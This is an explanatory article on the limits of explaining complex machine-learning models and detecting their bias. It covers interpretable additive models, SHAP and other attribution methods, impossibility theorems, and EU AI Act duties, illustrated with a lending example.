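# Limits of explainability and bias detection in complex machine-learning models, and how organisations manage them

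## What it means to explain a model and to test it for bias

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules come from past examples instead of from a programmer. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or qualify for a benefit. The people affected often want to know why a model produced a particular output (explainability), and they and their regulators also want to know whether its outputs differ between groups of people (bias detection). Nobody can fully explain the most capable models or fully test them for bias.

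Suppose a lender receives loan applications from 10,000 people a year. Its model estimates each applicant's probability of default (failure to repay) from income, debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income) and other inputs such as employment and past missed payments. The lender refuses the loan if that probability exceeds a threshold.

### From inputs to an output

The lender could use a weighted sum. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit-scoring example that multiplies income by −0.2, credit history by −0.3 and the number of recent defaults by 0.5, then adds the results. A reader can see that more income lowers the score and that each recent default raises it by half a point. This is an interpretable model, which means its formula or rules are simple enough to serve as the explanation.

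A neural network also computes weighted sums, but in successive layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed non-linear step to the total, such as replacing any negative value with zero. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until the last layer gives a probability. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,301 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions. A tree ensemble adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. Large tree ensembles and neural networks are complex models because they have too many interacting parts for a person to follow the calculation.

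Training sets the parameters. For a neural network, training starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's predictions with what past borrowers did, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the comparison and adjustment many thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. No engineer at the lender chose the value of any particular parameter, and probably none could say what that parameter is for.

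The lender's model is hard to explain even with full access to its parameters. The lender can print out all 12,301 numbers, and a clerk with a calculator could compute any applicant's score exactly, given a few weeks. The clerk would still not know whether the model gives lower scores to people who have recently changed jobs. That requires a statement that is much shorter than the calculation but still holds across many applicants, and the parameters do not include such statements. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a model opaque in practice when its weights and interconnections are too numerous. It adds that models are often opaque in principle too, because the system has set part of its own program and people may not know which elements came from human instructions and which from patterns in the data.

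Examining the network unit by unit does not help much, because many units respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Barez and colleagues describe this property, known as polysemanticity. Examining only the outputs is also insufficient, because two models can give identical outputs through different computations, and one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. For example, the lender's model might rely on a branch code that was correlated with default only during one careless sales campaign. It would still perform as well on the old records as a sounder model.

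*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) examines the training process. Training is sensitive to the starting weights and the data, and the weights and the error signal that adjusts them affect each other, much as in natural complex systems. The paper concludes that learning is hard to understand because of this complexity, not because of lack of access or human cognitive limits. This is persuasive for the learning process, but human limits surely also matter for a finished model, since an explanation has to be short enough for somebody to read.

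### Explaining one decision, explaining the model, justifying the decision

A refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision. In a worked example from Tajouri and colleagues, the applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model's average output is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8, above the threshold. A list of scores like this, one for each input, is called a feature attribution. It is a local explanation because it explains a single output.

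A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all applicants. One way to produce it is to average the size of each input's contribution, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score. In the same illustration, the averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for job. An auditor would find that ranking useful, but it can mislead about individuals, because an input that decides the outcome for 50 of the lender's 10,000 applicants and has no effect on the rest will rank near the bottom. With a complex model, both kinds of explanation are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training.

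Neither kind shows the applicant whether the refusal was right. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is an account of how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons that the person affected could accept. "Your income is below our threshold" is an explanation. A justification would give the reason for setting the threshold there, perhaps a policy against lending people more than they can repay. Their case study is Parcoursup, the French platform that matches school-leavers to university places. Its support service concentrates on how the algorithm works, and its designers hold that it complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly dispute neither point. They believe good marks should have earned them a place, and an accurate account of the matching procedure does not address that.

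Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm that lets people understand why its decision is correct helps them avoid bad outcomes better than a transparent one does. But a justification may not reflect the real reasons for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy. That reason could easily be a cover for wanting to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically mixed districts. To find out, someone has to know what the software does and why the company set it up that way, so justification does not remove the need for explanation. The law gives little guidance on what counts as an explanation, since neither the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, nor the AI Act, its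 law on artificial intelligence, defines the word.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, meaning what the model actually computes. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no sign that it is wrong.

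User studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached any answer. Asking people to grade faithfulness directly does not work either, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

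Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or they check whether similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. Each test relies on its own assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), results can vary by task and model, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it loses information and will differ from the model's behaviour for some input. A lender can reasonably ask how large the differences are and which applicants they affect.

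### Bias as a measurement and bias as unfairness

Bias, in the measurable sense, is a systematic difference in a model's outputs linked to an attribute. The lender's model is biased with respect to sex if it refuses women more often than men and the gap is larger than chance would produce. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it.

Whether the difference is unfair is a further judgement, and two people who agree on every figure can disagree about it. One may accept the difference because women in the lender's records did default more often. The other may reply that lower pay caused those defaults, and that the model now adds a second disadvantage. A model could also be unfair while refusing both groups at the same rate, if it turned away reliable payers in one and risky borrowers in the other. A test can measure such differences, but somebody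 at the lender, a regulator or a court still has to decide which ones count and how large a difference to tolerate. That decision is harder because measures of fairness can conflict.

Bias can enter at several points:

- The data may cover some people thinly. If the lender has granted few loans to recent immigrants, its model will estimate their risk poorly.
- The labels, here the record of who defaulted, may be skewed. Staff who quietly gave some customers extra time before recording a missed payment wrote their own leniency into the history from which the model learns.
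- The choice of target matters. A model that predicts any missed payment in the first year will count against people like the borrower who fell ill, missed two instalments and later repaid in full. A model that predicts the final loss may not.
- Use can add bias to a model that had little. Loan officers may overrule refusals for applicants who remind them of themselves, or a landlord may apply the score to tenants it was never meant for.

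The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, acknowledges that harmful bias can result from the actions of the organisations that use a system, called deployers, as well as those that build it.

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does not remove bias. Other inputs may be proxies, which carry information about the attribute without naming it. A home address can indicate ethnicity, and part-time work can indicate sex. A complex model can combine several weak proxies into a strong one, even when no single input looks suspicious.

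### Three meanings of "unsolved"

Researchers and regulators often describe complete explanation and comprehensive bias detection as unsolved problems. "Unsolved" can mean that a problem has been proved impossible to solve, that solving it is possible but would take too many resources, or that nobody has solved it yet. An organisation should respond differently in each case.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, a model that performs well, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Complete faithfulness is a strict standard, requiring that one could compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation, to any precision, for every input. The proof does not rule out a faithful account of part of a model's behaviour, and the lender's applicants rarely want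 more than that. But for models that perform well in complex environments, better tools will not produce an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

Cost is a less fixed limit, because prices can fall. Tracing a neural network's internal computations takes computing power, expert time and slow experiments. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for doing this recover the computation behind a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. A lab might pay for that to investigate one alarming output, but nobody would pay for it 10,000 times a year.

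Other shortcomings exist because the research is unfinished. The same survey acknowledges that accounts of a network's internals are often incomplete, scale badly and do not yet give reliable control over its behaviour. It calls these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", which is an expectation rather than a result. This expectation does not contradict Suzuki and Wang, because researchers can keep finding more of the mechanisms that matter without ever producing a short and complete description of the whole network.

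The limits of bias detection divide along similar lines. The best-known impossibility theorems show that a model cannot satisfy certain fairness measures all at once, but they do not make any particular difference between groups undetectable. Checking every combination of attributes is possible in principle, but the lender would need far more applicants than it has. A lender that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity has not tried to detect ethnic bias, so it has not shown that detection is impossible.

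### Why organisations must care

Refused applicants ask for reasons, and European Union law will soon impose duties too. The AI Act bans some practices and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including on bias, human oversight and documentation. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, which the Act lists in Annex III, and AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The lender's model is high-risk, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance page includes credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, even where a credit agency computes the score and another firm makes the decision. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In July 2026 the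 European Union postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

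## Why a complete explanation is too long to read, and when a simpler model avoids the problem

The lender's 12,301 parameters, together with the code that uses them, are a complete and faithful explanation of its network, but nobody learns anything by reading them. Larger models would also take too long to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading English at ordinary speed, day and night, would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits, which would take about 14 years to read. Their theorem gives conditions under which a much shorter text cannot be just as complete.

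### The theorem and its proof

The theorem relates the length of an explanation to two other quantities. One is perplexity, which measures how little probability a model assigned to the correct output. If the model assigned it a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. Good models have a low log perplexity on average.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a string from a given input, such as an answer from a user's question, without counting the length of the input.

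The inequality, with averages taken over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in the real environment, is:

E[−log Q(y | x)] + E[L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(y | x)] + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y for input x, so the first term is the average log perplexity. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(y | x) is the complexity of the output given the input, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. If we ignore the constant and the logarithmic term, log perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the task.

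The proof turns the explanation into a program for the output:

1. A completely faithful explanation allows a computer to calculate the model's probability for every possible output.
2. The computer lists the outputs in a fixed order and gives each one a slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability. A standard technique, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, identifies each slice by a binary number inside it. Wide slices need few digits, and an output with probability Q needs fewer than −log Q + 4.
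3. Anyone with the input, the explanation and those digits can redraw the slices and read off the output. The explanation and the digits, plus a fixed decoding routine, are therefore a program that produces the output.
4. That program cannot be shorter than the shortest one, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity.

The paper's appendix gives an extreme example of this effect, in which the only correct output is one particular string with no pattern. A model that has memorised the string has a log perplexity of zero, so a complete explanation must contain the string's entire complexity. A worse model could have a shorter explanation.

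### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody can calculate the complexity term for a real task. Suzuki and Wang infer that language is complex because programs generated text poorly until very large models arrived. The claim that no readable text could completely explain a good language model depends on this inference, which is plausible but is an empirical hypothesis.

The theorem barely constrains the lender's model. The outcome the model predicts, default or repayment, takes one bit, so the outcome's complexity is close to zero. Even a year's 10,000 outcomes, treated as one long output, have a complexity of at most about 10,000 bits, or roughly 1,400 characters of plain text. The inequality therefore allows a good lending model to have a short and complete explanation.

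Suzuki and Wang also leave for future work how long an explanation must be if small errors are allowed, and they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They use length as a stand-in for readability, which is hard to define. A very long explanation is unreadable, but a short one, such as a page of dense code, may be unreadable too. A long text that is easy to follow because it repeats itself does not avoid the problem, because it would have a short equivalent.

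Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) starts from the complexity of the model instead of the task. A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so any shorter explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. A large model may still have a short explanation, because a network with thousands of parameters may compute the same thing as a two-line formula, and its complexity is then that of the formula. Suzuki and Wang's result is stronger because it rules out such a formula whenever the task is complex and the model performs well.

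Rao also finds that an explanation covering a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one covering all of them. For models whose outputs change at a limited rate with their inputs, the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error, and suggests that some proposals implicitly require all three. A rule that requires the main reasons for a single refusal does not require that combination.

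### The cost of computing an explanation

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problems described here as hard have no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are the best-studied case. To score one input, the method takes every subset of the other inputs, measures how much the model's expected output changes when the input is added, and computes a weighted average of the changes. Each score requires 524,288 subsets for a model with 20 inputs and about 576 quadrillion for one with 60. Some models don't need this calculation. In a linear regression with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its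 value and its average.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which models have such shortcuts. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) does the same for models that add up one curve per input, which are described below. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) covers logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

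| Model and output | Exact Shapley values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, or a single decision tree | Tractable | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a number | Tractable | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a category | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Neural network | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Logistic regression that outputs a probability | Hard | *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* |
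| Sum of smooth curves that outputs a number | Tractable | Bassan and colleagues |
| Sum of smooth curves that outputs a yes or no | Hard | Bassan and colleagues |

The tractable entries for linear regression and trees assume that the method fills in missing inputs from a fixed reference case or by independent random draws. If the method has to respect the correlations in the lender's records, the computation becomes hard even for a single decision tree. Marzouk and Bassan (2025) found in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that, for neural networks whose internal values are restricted to two levels, fixing the width of the layers makes the computation tractable but limiting the number of layers does not.

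These results describe how computing time grows in the worst case. A lender whose model has 20 inputs could still compute exact scores by brute force. For larger models, practitioners use approximations such as KernelSHAP, which come without guarantees. This limit on computing time applies to one kind of explanation. Logistic regression is among the easiest models to read, yet exact Shapley values for its probabilities are hard to compute. Even exact scores can mislead, for reasons unrelated to computing time.

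### Reading a decision off an interpretable model

The lender could replace its network with a generalised additive model, which learns one curve for each input and adds up the readings:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ might be income and f₁ the curve for income. β₀ is a starting value, and every other β is a weight. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary weighted sum. A curve that bends can show, for example, that extra income lowers the risk of default steeply up to some level and hardly at all beyond it. In lending, the total is usually the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

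Suppose the lender trains such a model and an applicant's readings, with the weights already included, are as follows.

| Input | Applicant's value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.0 |
| Monthly income | 2,400 | +0.4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | +0.8 |
| Past missed payments | 2 | +1.1 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | −0.3 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

Log-odds of −1.0 correspond to a default probability of 27%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, it refuses this applicant, and the missed payments count most against them. If the applicant paid off enough debt to lower the ratio to 30%, where the curve might read +0.2, the total would fall to −1.6 and the probability to 17%, so the lender would approve the loan. The clerk can work this out on a calculator in a minute, and the explanation is exact because it is the same calculation the model uses to produce the score. *Additive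 Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) also distinguishes these curves, which make up the fitted model itself, from SHAP values, which summarise a fitted model.

Recent additive models differ mainly in how they learn the curve for each input. According to the overview in *FlagGAM* (2026), explainable boosting machines build each curve from many small decision trees, while neural additive models use a separate neural network for each input. Neural additive models are still readable because each network has only one input, so anyone can plot its output.

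A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, such as a high debt ratio being far riskier when income is low. Some versions therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs. With 20 inputs, a model that used all 190 possible pairs would be much harder to read. A readable model can also still be unfair. A curve for postcode shows how much location counts, but not whether location is a proxy for ethnicity. The city of Amsterdam still had to test for bias after choosing an explainable boosting machine to screen welfare applications.

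### Rudin's argument and the evidence on accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarises the concern that post-hoc explanations may not match the model's actual reasoning. Rudin added that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, because one could use the explanation instead. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least on tabular data like the lender's, where the rows and columns contain meaningful quantities.

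Bassan and colleagues show that some questions about a model can be hard to answer even if the model is considered interpretable. One is which smallest set of facts guarantees a refusal, whatever the applicant's other details. For explainable boosting machines and neural additive models, this question is hard if the inputs can take any value in a range. It is tractable if each input takes one of a few fixed values, because a computer can then tabulate the model's curve for each input and find the curve's highest and lowest points. A lender that sorts incomes into bands would have this advantage. These results only modestly weaken the case for simpler models, since the answers are at least as hard to get from an ordinary neural network, and usually harder.

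There is also no common scale of interpretability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) relied on structural proxies such as the size of a decision tree, because they saw no consistent way to compare different kinds of model, such as a tree and a set of curves. Decision trees count as interpretable models, but nobody could take in one with 5,000 branches.

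The most important dispute is about accuracy, and on tabular data the evidence mostly favours Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Billa and colleagues cite a later comparison of additive models, by Kruschel and others, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost, two widely used kinds of tree ensemble.

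Newer interpretable models also perform about as well as complex ones, with exceptions. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performed about as well on tabular data as its complex counterpart. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that equalled XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three. On one of those three, it did no better than logistic regression. Each paper tests its own model, and Billa and colleagues warn that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method.

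Billa and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared the methods only with one another, so their results help with choosing an interpretable model but do not show how much less accurate it would be than a complex one. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best. For sorting cases into two classes, which is the lender's task, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would be, so the lender would have to try several. Methods that keep the model small took much longer to train.

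It should then compare the best interpretable model with its network. Suppose the network classifies 90.5% of applicants correctly and the interpretable model 90.0%. With 10,000 applicants a year, the difference is 50 people. *General Pitfalls* advises choosing the complex model only if the gain is both statistically significant and relevant in practice, and leaves that judgement to the practitioner. Most lenders would probably accept 50 more errors a year to be able to check every decision, but a hospital screening for a fatal disease might not.

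### Language models built to be interpretable

Using one curve per input does not work for text, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Researchers have instead tried to make the inner workings of language models easier to understand. Barez and colleagues list several approaches, including training that limits how many internal features are active at once or how many earlier words the network draws on.

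In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, and freezing only the circuit badly damaged it.

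The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should dilute that average, and the model indeed chose the wrong closing bracket on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

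Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, which the team had picked because they seemed simple. The team concedes that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as one would expect from Suzuki and Wang's theorem. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. To test an explanation, the researchers removed the weight and checked whether performance fell only where the explanation implied it would.

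In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a less demanding design with smaller trade-offs. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has a layer just before the output that expresses the network's internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. A user can see exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a given word, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

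Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. That gap combines the effects of the design and of less training. Madsen and colleagues also trained models with and without the concept layer in separate experiments that varied computing power a thousandfold. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. This is encouraging, although 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

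The trade-off is small partly because the design explains only the last step. The remainder has no labels, so any influence it has on the output is unexplained. The concept scores come from a conventional transformer with billions of parameters. A user might learn that the concept "legal advice" made a word more likely, but not how the network calculated that concept's score.

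## Scores for how much each input mattered

If the lender keeps its neural network, it cannot read the reasons for a refusal directly from the model, as it could with a sum of curves. Lenders in this position usually use feature attribution instead, which gives each input a score for how much it mattered. The best-known attribution methods belong to the SHAP family.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

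SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

Suppose the lender's model had only two inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio. For one applicant, the expected default risk is 0.10 without either input, 0.30 with income alone, 0.25 with the debt ratio alone and 0.35 with both. How much income adds to the risk depends on whether it is included before or after the debt ratio, so the method averages over both orders.

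| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt ratio | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 |
| Debt ratio, then income | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Average (the score) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The scores add up to 0.25, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.35. For any number of inputs, the score of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

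The sum covers every subset S of the inputs other than i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, d is the number in the model, and v(S) is the expected output with only the inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always 1/2.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four attractive conditions at once. The scores add up to the total being explained, inputs that always make the same difference get equal scores, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two models are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two models. But *ShapShift* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in predictions, warns that each score depends on which other factors the analysis includes. An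 honest presentation therefore has to show all of those factors.

The conditions also don't define "without the debt ratio". A network cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to substitute a value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares ways to do this, such as drawing debt ratios at random from other applicants or drawing them only from applicants with the same income. These two give the same scores only if the inputs are independent.

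Each option has a drawback. Random draws can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and the scores then depend on how the model treats applicants it will never see. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the same problem in models of physical systems, where random draws produce states the system would not normally reach. Matching on income avoids this problem but can give a score to an input the model ignores. If the model used only the debt ratio, income would still get a score, because learning an applicant's income would change the expected debt ratio and therefore the expected output.

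An input's score also depends on the baseline, the group the applicant is compared with. Two missed payments will get a large score if the lender compares the applicant with people it approved, and a small one if it compares the applicant with people it refused. Each score is correct for the comparison it measures.

A single score per input also hides how inputs act together. In the example, income alone adds 0.20 and the debt ratio alone adds 0.15, but together they add only 0.25 because they partly carry the same information. SHAP splits the overlap of 0.10 equally, so income's score of 0.15 matches neither the effect of adding income first (0.20) nor the effect of adding it last (0.10). *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some simple functions, any set of single-input scores must misstate the effect of adding or removing some inputs. In the paper's calculations,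 the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The paper also proves that scoring groups of inputs can remove the error. In the example, this would take a score of −0.10 for income and the debt ratio together, in addition to 0.20 for income alone and 0.15 for the debt ratio alone.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most, and uses the sum's weights as scores. The copies are altered at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this with one dataset and one type of model. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the inputs more than replacing an input's exact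 values with bands did, but both effects were small. Most of the instability was in the size of the scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in tests on synthetic data.

Integrated Gradients works on models that have gradients, which rules out trees. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as an applicant with every input at zero, and moves in a straight line to the real applicant x. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the input moved:

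IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the one-input model f(x) = x², the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6 as x moves from 0 to 3, so it averages 3. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9, which is the whole change in the output. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output.

### Why a score does not predict the effect of a change

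A high score for the debt ratio does not mean that paying off some debt would help a refused applicant, and a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores that input. An applicant who sees the high score will probably draw the first conclusion, and a researcher who sees the zero may draw the second.

In the model f(x) = x, raising the input by one raises the output by one. But at the average input the score is zero, because the output equals the average output and there is no difference to divide up. Someone who knew that the model was a straight line could still work out its slope from any other input by dividing the score by the input's distance from the average, but nobody has that knowledge about a neural network.

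Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

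The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

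Suppose a user wants to decide from the score whether the predicted risk rises or falls with the debt ratio near this applicant. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the score can guarantee a better combination of correct "rises" and correct "falls" than a coin toss. The proof constructs two models that the score cannot tell apart:

1. Choose a model in which the risk rises with the debt ratio near the applicant, and choose any score.
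2. If the model depends on no other input, completeness and linearity make the score equal to the output here minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Bend the model far from the applicant, which changes the average but not the local behaviour, until the score equals the chosen number.
4. Do the same for a model in which the risk falls. The two models now have the same score and respond in opposite ways.

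This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, and proved that for a very simple family of random curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at detecting whether it was noticeable. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method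 was close to guessing. The researchers saw no way to know in advance which method would work without already knowing a good deal about the model.

Their alternative is to make the change and run the model again. If the output can change only at a limited rate, they can calculate how many runs are enough. For ten inputs that may each move by 5%, about 20,000 runs will find over 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1%, without any false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and the same formula gives only five runs for a single input. The lender can therefore tell an applicant almost instantly whether a debt ratio of 30% instead of 45% would have changed the result. That answer describes only how the model responds to a changed input, whereas an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs also loses their years in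 the old job. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions, too, measure causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was possible given the output alone. SHAP scores are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but informative if the functions cannot be too steep or too curved. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this. This supports Rudin's argument for using an interpretable model in the first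 place.

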